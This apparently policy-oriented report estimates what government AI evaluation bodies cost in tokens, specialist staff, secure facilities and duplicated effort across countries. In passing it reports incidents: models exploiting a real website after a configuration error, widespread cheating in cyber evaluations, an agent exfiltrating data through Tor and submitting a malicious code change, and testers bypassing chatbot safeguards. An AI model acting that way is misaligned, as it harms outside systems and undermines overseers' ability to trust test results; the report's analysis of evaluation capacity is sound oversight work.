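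In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts each, or roughly 2,000 trials. He ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so he could compare the full and shortened scores on the same data. The tool would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The two scores differed by an average of 0.006 and at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1.

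Early stopping is riskiest when a model almost always fails, because a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop, so it keeps sampling longer. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately.

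The savings are smaller for the most expensive tests. Pilditch used public benchmarks of short questions and writing tasks, where ten repeats of 200 questions leave plenty to cut. The Last Ones is one task with ten long attempts. Reaching the precision he required, a range no more than five points wide, would take the roughly 1,600 attempts in the table, so a body that waited for it would save nothing. AISI acknowledges that leaner designs may save fewer trials but argues that cutting even a few is worthwhile when each one is long. The tool will probably save money on routine benchmarks, and testers could spend it on extra attempts at the hard tasks.

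### Staff time for each model

Specialists also have to arrange access, tune prompts and tools, and check what the model did. The conditions of access have recently become more demanding, and each new condition adds work before a run begins. On 29 July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models by Irregular, a configuration error gave the models access to the public internet, where they exploited a real website's domain. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

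Reading transcripts takes longer as attempts grow. Most of the tokens counted in a long attempt are text the model rereads. If only 1% of a 100-million-token attempt is new text, that is 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it, and 500 hours to read ten such attempts. No body can read every transcript in full, so testers use software to find the passages worth reading.

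Skipping the transcripts to save money is risky. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers can't tell from a score alone whether a model had the skill or found a shortcut. The institute has since introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such tools should reduce the hours needed per model, but someone still has to decide whether a suspicious success counts.

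### What one cyber evaluation might cost

The estimate below combines these pieces to illustrate roughly what it costs to test one model's cyber abilities. It assumes that every attempt uses its full token allowance, that tokens cost between $1 and $10 per million, and that a specialist costs $5,000 a week including overheads. The staff time of 16 to 32 person-weeks is a guess.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
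|---|---|---|
| 71 tasks, 5 attempts each | $18,000 | $178,000 |
| 40 attempts at The Last Ones | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Staff | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | About $100,000 | About $380,000 |

If the company supplied free tokens, the total would fall to the staff cost. Even the high estimate is only about 5% of UK AISI's budget per model, which is £5.5 million. A body that tests for several dangers would pay a similar amount for each one, but it would still spend most of its money on things other than running the tests. At these prices, a government that already has the tasks, specialists and secure systems can test another model quite cheaply.

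### Studies with people

To measure how much a model would help a person do something dangerous, testers can give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare the results. Testing the model by itself does not show this. Running the study in a laboratory, where participants use physical materials, can also reveal obstacles that a written test would miss.

Hong and colleagues (2026) report a trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work with AI models or with only the internet, on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the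 five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. By the formula for comparing success rates, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, so such a study would be expensive.

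The time of the 153 participants alone is a large cost. If each spent one working week in the laboratory, the total would be over 6,000 hours, as much as three or four people work in a year. Supervisors, materials and safety measures would add to this. Most of this spending would recur for each new model, because the result applies only to the models that participants used. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and stronger models were available by the time the results appeared. A later trial could reuse the design and perhaps the tasks, but it would need new participants in both groups to make a fair comparison.

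A study that tests an easier step costs less and may give a clearer answer. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus with AI as with only the internet. The British institute checked the plans in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured a different outcome, since a person can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. A body with little money could run plan-writing studies often and pay for full laboratory trials only when those studies or a model's test scores suggest a large change.

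### Secure places to run the tests

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. On 28 July 2026 security monitoring at AISI, the British institute, detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to its most capable models and isolated the affected machines. In October it identified the agent's model as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

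AISI, the best-funded body, had not finished securing its test environment two months after the incident, according to its 1 October update on security changes to its tests of frontier models. Most of this work is a fixed cost, because every later test uses the same protections. A smaller body that runs similar cyber tests needs much the same protection, because an escaped agent can do as much damage from a small institute as from a large one.

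Some tests also require a body to hold a company's model on its own computers, for example when testers want to examine the weights. That makes the body a target for anyone who wants to steal the model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger American testing centre, cites other researchers' hypothesis that 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors (GPUs) would be enough for a secure cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000. The cluster can be small because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

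The processors would be a minor part of the cost. At an assumed $40,000 each, 128 would cost about $5 million and 512 about $20 million. The proposal estimates that setting up the whole centre, which would have other duties besides testing, would cost $155 million to $275 million. It calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to resist attacks by hostile states. According to the proposal, neither existing data centres nor AI companies' laboratories are that secure, so the government would have to pay for new research as well as construction.

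The lower set-up figure, spread over five years, comes to $31 million a year, or about $2.6 million per model for a body that tests 12 models a year and about $390,000 for one that tests 80. A body could avoid this expense by testing models only on the companies' own servers, but it would have to give up some tests that need the weights. The Federation of American Scientists proposal falls between these two options, with a secure core for sensitive work and existing government laboratories for the rest.

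### Which costs are rising and which may fall

Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the token bill for running benchmarks on the newest models was rising, even though the price of reaching any given score was falling quickly. An ordinary customer can wait for a cheaper model that does the same job, but an evaluation body has to test the newest one. Newer models also tend to use more tokens reasoning before they answer.

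Longer tasks add to the increase. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for cyber and software tasks grow nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. There is a good deal of variation around this trend. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, tests matched to the best models would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year, and the total cost would rise unless the price per token fell just as fast. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on a single software project in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI.

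Better methods could slow the increase. AISI is trying to forecast performance at high token limits from cheaper runs, and to identify the smallest limit that gives a meaningful answer. If the forecasts work, a body could reserve its longest runs for models that show signs of a dangerous ability in cheaper runs. But a forecast could fail badly if a new model, unlike earlier ones, could make good use of a large token allowance.

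Fixed costs may fall as AI models take over some of the work of building tests. Coding agents can write tasks, assemble simulated networks and look for mistakes. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to find configuration errors in its own research platform, work its engineers would otherwise have to do. Specialists would still have to check that each new task measures the intended ability, and people would still have to provide the baselines. Automation might therefore reduce the cost of writing a large suite without reducing the cost of validating it.

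These trends would lower the efficient scale. In the earlier illustration, a body's annual fixed cost was 20 times the cost of testing one more model, and its efficient scale was 80 models a year. If automation halved the fixed cost and longer runs doubled the per-model cost, the ratio would fall to 5 and the efficient scale to 20 models a year. A secure facility could reverse this by raising the fixed cost. The set-up cost in the American proposal is $31 million a year, whereas automating test writing could save at most $500,000, the cost of 5,000 hours of specialist work at $100 an hour.

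## How many people and how much money does a credible body need?

Testing one more model's cyber abilities costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so most of a body's budget goes to having the right people and systems ready before the model arrives. The number of people depends on how many kinds of expertise the work requires and the minimum number of people needed to cover each one safely.

### Eight kinds of expertise

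A body that covers the main dangers needs specialists in cyber-attacks, in chemistry and biology, and in autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. They write the tasks and judge whether success on them would matter outside the test. Safeguards specialists try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. All of them depend on elicitation specialists to tune prompts and tools, statisticians to decide how many attempts are enough, engineers to run the test platform, and security staff to contain the agents and prevent theft.

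The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call, divides the work into narrower roles. The Commission wants ten kinds of technologist, including specialists in computing infrastructure, auditing and forecasting, along with lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. It expects to fill about 40 posts during 2027 if the budget allows. Even if all 40 went to technologists, there would be an average of four of each kind.

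The AI Office has also begun to define what qualifies an evaluator. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring the outside evaluators that AI companies hire under the EU's rules. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should have expertise in the relevant danger, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gives examples of relevant experience: red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), trials that compare people with and without a model's help, and tests of the model's internal workings.

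The criteria are a sensible checklist for a government body, although the workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission itself appoints, and the office may still revise its views. The standard on skills requires both subject knowledge, such as chemistry, and engineering skills, such as prompt tuning, so a body has to hire both chemists and engineers. Financial independence also costs money. Using free tokens from the companies would save a body millions of dollars a year, but it would make it harder to show that the companies had not influenced its findings.

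### Why one specialist per field is too few

A body with only one specialist in a field could not test in that field while that person was away. An employee with 25 days of leave, 8 public holidays, 8 days of illness and 5 days of training is away for 46 of the year's 260 weekdays, or nearly a fifth. Someone else has to check a specialist's work before it reaches a minister, so the body needs at least two people at work in every field when a model arrives. The table gives the chance of meeting this requirement if each person is away a fifth of the time, independently of the others.

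| People per field | Technical staff for eight fields | Chance that one field has two people at work | Chance that all eight do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64% | 3% |
| 3 | 24 | 90% | 42% |
| 4 | 32 | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 99% | 95% |

Four people in each of the eight fields, or 32 in all, looks like a reasonable minimum. The true chances of having each field covered are somewhat lower because holidays cluster in August and December, although staff who can work in two fields would raise them.

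Short testing windows raise the number further. The earlier estimate for one cyber evaluation assumed 16 to 32 person-weeks. If a company gives access four weeks before release, four to eight people can finish in time. If it gives two weeks, the body needs eight to sixteen people at work, or ten to twenty on the payroll to allow for absences. Speed has been one of UK AISI's strengths. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute published its results within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, although its staff had probably started work before then.

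### Pay and contracts

UK AISI departs from normal civil-service rules to hire specialists. According to Farrell, it pays technical experts double the regular civil-service salary by classifying the cost as research and development, which falls under capital spending. It also uses a faster approval procedure for recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that many of the institute's technical posts are open to nearly all nationalities. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical.

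The EU AI Office hires under tighter constraints. Its job postings listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look, but technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

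Contracts are also short. The European Commission offers the 2027 recruits an initial one-year contract that can be extended to a maximum of six years. A team of 40 on such terms would lose about seven people a year to the six-year limit even if nobody left early. Farrell wants the Commission to move toward permanent posts. Fixed terms may suit people who want a spell in government between industry jobs, much like Kratsios's "tours of duty", but they would give up a good deal of pay for a contract that comes up for renewal every year.

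Governments that cannot match private pay can make better use of their specialists by putting them all in one place. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes this as the reasoning for a single central AI regulator in Poland, and compares it with similar arguments about financial supervisors. Governments can also bring in outside experts. The European Commission appoints independent experts, mostly academics, to a scientific panel for renewable 24-month terms, and it called a special meeting of the panel in October 2026 after companies lost control of models. It has also put out a €9 million tender for third-party model evaluations. Outsiders can add expertise, but panel members with other jobs are unlikely to be free for a two-week test at short notice.

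### What others have estimated

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes an expanded version of the American centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The memo bases these figures on the centre's proposed functions, which are to test models, warn the president in an emergency and research AI reliability. Between 40% and 60% of staff would do technical research, 25% to 35% would work on security, including attempts to misuse models, and the rest would work on policy and support.

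The running cost is about $840,000 per technical employee at the low end and just over $1 million at the high end. UK AISI's budget comes to about $890,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, so the proposal would fund each American employee at roughly the British level. This may be partly because the memo uses UK AISI's initial £100 million as one of its comparisons. A body that only tested models would not need the emergency role or all of the research, so the lower half of the range is more relevant to it.

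The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a more detailed estimate in 2026. It listed the tasks the government had given the centre, estimated the staff needed for each, and priced every post at $350,000 a year. That is roughly the top salary on the normal federal pay scale, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. The Institute then added support staff, 10% for overheads, 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. The total was $84 million a year for a centre that could do everything the government had asked of it, and $26 million for a "limited" version that ran basic evaluations. Without the percentage additions, these budgets would pay for about 185 and 57 people respectively.

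The Institute seems too optimistic in expecting that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so that staff can move from building tests to running them. UK AISI's expert-level cyber challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. If tests need replacing every year or two, the centre would have to keep paying for much of the $24.6 million a year that the Institute sets aside for building evaluations and standards. The Institute also checked its staff numbers against UK AISI and other existing organisations, so its agreement with British spending is not independent evidence that British spending is right.

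The figure proposed in Congress rests on less analysis. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Transformer explains that $20 million was the ceiling the House Appropriations Committee had set for bills of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

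The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, telling the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre required and that he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill reached the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on "critical technical experts", because the right number was unclear too. His $100 million is an informed politician's judgement, but it falls within the Federation of American Scientists' range and near the larger estimate from the Institute for Progress. The White House had asked for much less, $27 million for 2027, although it prepared that request before Mythos Preview appeared.

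The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement duties. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), then a member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 people to implement the AI rules. The office had about 85 employees at the time, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act.

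These European numbers cover lawyers, case handlers and paralegals as well as testers, so they don't estimate how many testers a body needs. If half of the 160 were technical staff, the office would have 80, the bottom of the Federation of American Scientists' range. The office is still well short of 160. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If those 38 and the 40 recruits planned for 2027 all came on top of the 40 or so people in the safety unit, the total would be about 120, though Pour Demain would presumably also count some of the compliance unit's existing staff.

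### An illustrative budget for three kinds of body

The budget below compares a body that only interprets other people's results, one that tests a single risk (such as cyber-attacks), and one that tests cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. The staff numbers follow from the arithmetic on absences and testing windows. A team of ten specialists, with eight at work, can put 16 person-weeks into a two-week window, enough for a cyber evaluation at the low end of the earlier estimate. The single-risk body also has four people for elicitation and statistics, four for engineering and four for security. The full-range body has eight for elicitation, four for statistics, twelve for engineering and eight for security.

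The interpreting body has two specialists in each of the four areas and two statisticians. Its teams can be smaller because it has no tests to finish before a release. All three bodies have one manager, policy adviser or administrator for every two technical staff. Every employee costs $350,000 a year, the rate that the Institute for Progress used.

The two testing bodies test 12 models a year, about as many as UK AISI. Each area needs twice as many tokens as the cyber evaluation described earlier, to allow for elicitation, at $5 per million tokens. That probably overstates the cost in chemistry and biology, where extra tokens seem to help less. Each area also needs $1 million a year for new tasks and human baselines, and the full-range body spends another $2 million on studies with people. The $1 million and $2 million figures are guesses, as are the security costs.

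| Per year | Interprets others' results | Tests one risk | Tests all four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 10 | 22 | 72 |
| Other staff | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| Staff cost | $5.3m | $11.6m | $37.8m |
| Tokens | $0.2m | $2.6m | $10.4m |
| Tasks, baselines and studies | None | $1m | $6m |
| Security | $0.3m | $2m | $4m |
| Total | About $6m | About $17m | About $58m |

Staff are the largest cost for all three bodies, at about two-thirds of the total for the two testing bodies and nine-tenths for the third. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, mostly about staff.

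| Change | Interprets others' results | Tests one risk | Tests all four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double salaries for technical staff | $8m | $21m | $72m |
| Other staff in UK AISI's 2025 proportion (160 for 90 technical) | $10m | $27m | $90m |
| Only one other employee for every eight technical | $4m | $14m | $49m |
| Twice as many risk specialists, to test two models at once | Not applicable | $22m | $79m |
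| A secure facility for holding companies' models | Not applicable | Not applicable | $89m |

The proportion of non-technical staff matters more than their pay. Using the British proportion probably overstates the cost, because the budget prices administrators at the same rate as senior engineers. The secure facility costs $31 million a year, the earlier figure based on the Federation of American Scientists proposal. The table leaves out the cost of running it. With double salaries, the British staff proportion and the facility, the full-range body would cost about $135 million, still within the Federation's range.

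The budget also gives a rough estimate of efficient scale. Testing one more model costs about $870,000 in tokens across the four areas and about $780,000 in staff time. The staff figure assumes 24 person-weeks per area at about $8,100 a week, which is the weekly cost of an employee on $350,000 who works 43 weeks a year and is higher than the $5,000 in the earlier cyber estimate. Each additional model therefore costs $1.65 million, and about $38 million of the $58 million budget is fixed. By the earlier 4F/c rule, the body would reach efficient scale at a little over 90 models a year. At 12 models, its average cost is $4.9 million each, nearly three times the cost of testing one more.

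### Respected work from a few dozen people

Some small organisations have done work that governments and companies take seriously, which suggests that a body can be credible with fewer than 72 technical staff. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has built its reputation with a few dozen people. Epoch AI, another small non-profit, built the MirrorCode software benchmark.

These groups are closest to the single-risk body in the budget. METR mainly measures autonomy, and does not have to maintain a chemistry laboratory or advise ministers on every danger. Its small size also limits its work, since it has to estimate how long humans take on most of its longest tasks. Its record is good evidence that a couple of dozen specialists can produce credible findings on one subject, but weak evidence of how many a government needs to cover four.

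The American centre is harder to dismiss, because it covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and rival countries' models on $10 million to $15 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists asked for a budget several times as large, but acknowledged that the centre had consistently produced rigorous evaluations and earned strong credibility with industry and government. If the staff comparison with UK AISI covers technical employees, the centre has at most about 33, almost exactly the minimum of 32, or four in each of eight fields.

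That suggests a fourth kind of body, one that covers every area thinly. Its 32 technical and 16 other staff would cost $16.8 million. If it tested four models a year instead of twelve, its tokens would cost $3.5 million. If it borrowed half of its tasks, the rest would cost $3 million. Security would still cost the full $4 million. The total is about $27 million, less than half the cost of the larger full-range body and about the same as the White House's request for 2027.

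The thin body would be slower. A team of four, with about three at work, would need five weeks to put 16 person-weeks into one area, unless it borrowed colleagues from other teams. Its results would often arrive after a release, too late to influence the company's decision, though officials could still use them to warn the public or protect networks. The size a credible body needs therefore depends on the decision its findings are meant to inform. Officials who need a reliable answer within two weeks in all four areas need something close to the $58 million body, while those who can wait a month or more could manage with about half that budget.

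Other parts of the US government may also have contributed to the American centre's results. The Institute for Progress expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with departments that already employ experts in them, so its budget for the centre leaves out some of those experts. A country without such departments would have to hire the experts itself or do without those tests.

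## What is wasted when many countries build the same thing?

In the illustrative budget, a body that tests frontier models for four kinds of danger costs about $58 million a year. If ten countries each built one, they would spend a total of $580 million a year, but companies would not release any more models to test. Part of the extra $522 million would be wasted. How much depends on what the later bodies can copy from the first and whether they do anything the first does not.

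### The cost of overlap

If N bodies all test the same M models in a year, they spend N(F + cM) between them, while a single body would spend F + cM, its fixed cost plus c for each model. The overlap is the difference, (N − 1)(F + cM). If the later bodies can copy a share s of the fixed cost for free, for example because the first one publishes its software, the overlap falls to

(N − 1) × [(1 − s)F + cM]

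In the $58 million budget, F is about $38 million, and testing 12 models adds about $20 million. The table applies the formula to ten such bodies.

| Share of fixed cost copied (s) | Total spending | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $580m | $522m |
| 20% | $512m | $454m |
| 50% | $409m | $351m |
| All | $238m | $180m |

Even if the bodies could copy everything the fixed cost pays for, $180 million of overlap would remain, because all ten pay to test the same 12 models. They can reduce this only by dividing the models among themselves or relying on one another's results. The overlap is an upper limit on the waste, since a second test of a model can catch a mistake in the first.

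### Ten bodies that are all too small

The formula assumes that every body is large enough to test well. Suppose ten governments each spend $5.8 million, a tenth of the full budget. Together they spend $58 million, the price of one full body, so comparing their spending would show no overlap. But $5.8 million pays for 16 people at $350,000 each and leaves almost nothing for tokens, tasks or security. Even if all 16 were technical, there would be only two for each of the eight kinds of expertise, and the body would have two people at work in every field only 3% of the time. None of the ten could give a minister a reliable result in all four areas before a release, so the whole $58 million would be wasted.

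Fewer bodies could share the same money and still do credible work. Two would have $29 million each, slightly more than the $27 million a body needs to cover all four areas slowly. Three would have $19 million each, more than the $17 million budget for a body that tests one kind of danger. Four would have $14.5 million each, which is less than that budget. These budgets are illustrative, and a country with lower salaries could manage with less.

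A body with $5.8 million could still interpret other people's results, which costs about $6 million a year in the same budget. This is useful only if someone else produces results, and if all ten bodies did it, they would have little to interpret except what companies published about their own models.

Some bodies are small because they are new. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's staff at around a dozen in 2024, far fewer than the 32 that eight fields seem to require, and it later earned a good reputation. Money spent while a body is below the required size is a reasonable start-up cost if its budget keeps rising, but is wasted if it doesn't.

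### What free software saves

UK AISI released Inspect, its free testing platform, in May 2024. Testers can use it to score answers, compare models and keep detailed logs. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other skills. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, up from just over 50 in 2024.

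Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Apollo's experience gives a rough idea of the saving. If six engineers needed six months to build comparable software, that would be three years of work, or about $1 million at $350,000 a year. Nine later bodies would together make a one-time saving of about $9 million. That is worth having, but it is under 2% of one year's overlap in the first row of the table.

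The Engineering Playbook, which AISI published two years after Inspect, covers the systems around the software, including safe places to run untrusted code, controls on what researchers send to companies' models and how much that costs, and computers for running the largest open-weight models. AISI says much of this work is "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". A new body can copy the designs, but it still needs people to run the systems and keep them secure. In July 2026 AISI itself was advertising for security engineers to build secure platforms. It also warns that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need stronger isolation, so a body that copies today's test environment will have to keep improving it.

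Advice is also easy to copy. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that many countries wanted to learn from what the institute was doing. Advice on hiring, for example, could spare a new body some expensive mistakes.

### Secret tasks, secure buildings and clearances

Task suites are harder to share than software. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted information by the harm a leak could do. She considered software and general testing standards safe to share with the whole Network. She put detailed test methods, including the tasks and the techniques for eliciting dangerous abilities, in a grey area. Sharing these would help more institutes run tests, but it could also help an attacker get the same behaviour from a model. She thought pre-release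 test results and access to unreleased models should go to a few trusted allies at most.

Each additional body that holds a suite of tasks makes a leak more likely. If each of ten bodies had a 2% chance a year of leaking a shared suite, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% a year (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Sharing would still save a lot of money. In the illustrative budget, ten separate suites cost $40 million a year, while one shared suite would cost $4 million plus an 18% chance of having to replace it. The main reason not to share is therefore the damage a leak could do, which is greatest for tasks about making viruses or weapons. A government could reasonably keep those to itself and share many of its cyber challenges.

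Each country that wants a secure facility must pay to build and guard its own. A published design would save only some of the architects' and engineers' time. If all ten bodies wanted to hold companies' model weights, the nine extra facilities would add $279 million to the annual overlap, at the earlier figure of $31 million a year each. Storing the weights in ten places instead of one would also give thieves more targets.

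Each government grants its own security clearances to individuals, so a specialist whom the British have vetted can't simply start reading American secrets. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, argues that the US government lacks the hiring and clearance mechanisms to bring in outside experts as fast as a crisis demands. Suppose vetting takes three months, during which a new employee can't do classified work. Each recruit then costs about $88,000 in lost time. A body with 72 technical staff that replaces a sixth of them every year would lose about $1 million a year, which is tolerable. The delay can matter more than the money, because a body that needs another biologist for a two-week test can't wait three months.

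The next table estimates how much of the $38 million fixed cost a later body could avoid by copying. The costs come from the illustrative budget, and the shares are guesses.

| Part of the fixed cost | Cost per year | Share copied | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | $4.2m | Half | $2.1m |
| Tasks and human baselines, including specialists' time | $8.6m | Half | $4.3m |
| Security staff and systems | $6.8m | A tenth | $0.7m |
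| Elicitation and statistics staff | $4.2m | None | None |
| Studies with people | $2m | None | None |
| Managers, policy advisers and administrators | $12.6m | None | None |
| Total | $38.4m | 18% | $7.1m |

The saving would fall to 7% of the fixed cost if governments shared no tasks, and rise to about 35% if they shared all their tasks and software. Even then, ten bodies would duplicate about $400 million of spending a year. Most of the fixed cost pays for staff that each body needs for itself, so open-source software does more to help new bodies start sooner than to reduce their running costs.

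### Why experts are scarcer than money

A parliament can double a budget quickly, but training someone to test frontier models takes years. Ten bodies with 72 technical staff each would need 720 people, about seven times as many as UK AISI has. They would have to recruit most of them from AI companies, universities or one another.

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The effect of extra public money depends on how many of these people would move for higher pay. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people rises when pay rises by 1%. If all governments together double their spending on specialists and the elasticity is e, pay rises by a factor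 of 2^(1/(1 + e)) and the number of specialists by a factor of 2^(e/(1 + e)).

| Elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in number of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 12% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |

In the top row, governments spend twice as much and employ an eighth more people. Existing staff earn more, which may keep some of them from leaving, but most of the new money buys no additional testing.

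Companies pay so much more than governments that an ordinary public-sector rise probably tempts few people away from them, which points towards the top of the table. But many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes Xander Davies, an American who leads the institute's attacks on models' safeguards and chose the job over one at a technology company in San Francisco. People like him seem to come for the work, the colleagues and early access to new models. A new body with ten staff can offer less of all three, so it may have to pay more than AISI to attract the same person.

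Governments also lose staff to each other. The EU AI Office, for example, lost staff to UK AISI in 2025. If the EU responded by raising its pay, the two bodies would together spend more to employ the same number of testers. The problem should ease over time, because higher pay and interesting jobs persuade more students to enter the field. It is worst for governments that set up their evaluation bodies within the same year or two.

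Coordinating many bodies also takes up their experts' time. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that the G7, the UN, the OECD and several other organisations all make demands on the same small group of officials who know the subject. Ten bodies that cooperated only in pairs would have 45 relationships to maintain. Meeting as one Network is simpler, but each member still has to send someone who could otherwise be testing models.

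### What many testers cost the companies

A company that opens an unreleased model to outside testers has to set up secure access, often prepare a version that refuses fewer requests, answer the testers' questions and discuss their findings. If that takes six weeks of staff time for each body, at an assumed $20,000 a week, ten bodies cost the company $1.2 million per model. Giving each body free tokens for tests in all four areas would add about $870,000 at $5 per million tokens, or $8.7 million for ten bodies, although running the model presumably costs the company less than that price.

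The largest developers can afford $10 million per model, but it is harder for them to free the engineers who know the model best in the weeks before a release. If ten bodies tested in turn for two weeks each, testing would last 20 weeks. Testing in parallel would avoid the delay, but ten outside groups would then be using a less guarded version of the model at the same time, and any of them could make a mistake. One tester's mistake can also make it harder for the company to serve the others if the company tightens its procedures in response, as OpenAI may do after Irregular's configuration error.

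Different bodies may ask the same question in slightly different ways, so a company has to answer it again each time. CSIS gave the example of a company having to prove a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which it called inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Thurnherr expects companies to have less of this work if institutes agree on their methods, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says companies would prefer some harmonisation.

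None of these arguments rests on a measured cost. The CSIS example also fits mandatory rules better than voluntary testing, because a company that finds ten voluntary testers too many can turn some away, but it cannot turn away the EU AI Office. Companies also benefit from testing. Davies's team needed about six hours to get round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute passes such findings to companies so that they can fix the problems. The first skilled team to attack a model probably helps the company more than enough to justify the work involved, but a tenth team trying the same attacks would find much less that was new.

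### The redundancy criticism and the reply

In October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had such an institute, Araujo and colleagues discussed the objection that these institutes are redundant, and described three kinds of overlap. Institutes in rich countries might bypass organisations such as the UN, which already include China and developing countries. Institutes might also repeat the work of international standards bodies, which have the expertise and legitimacy to set standards, and so blur responsibility and add bureaucracy. Finally, they might repeat one another's work. Most institutes ran general tests that were not specific to their own country, so each new institute would probably add less than the one before.

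The same study offered several replies. Traditional international organisations are often too slow for AI, and institutes could add speed and technical skill to the standards work. New institutes could specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important in chipmaking, could work on governing computing power, while Britain and Canada could use their researchers to advance the science. Smaller countries could share a regional institute. The Network could have an inner circle of members with fuller access to information than the outer circles, an idea that IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* also supports. Some redundancy is useful as another line of defence, and an institute can help other agencies in its own government build expertise.

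Araujo and colleagues also saw two problems with their proposal. An institute that only does research and one inside a regulator may not be able to share what they know about a model. Countries that compete over AI may not want to depend on each other for a whole area of testing.

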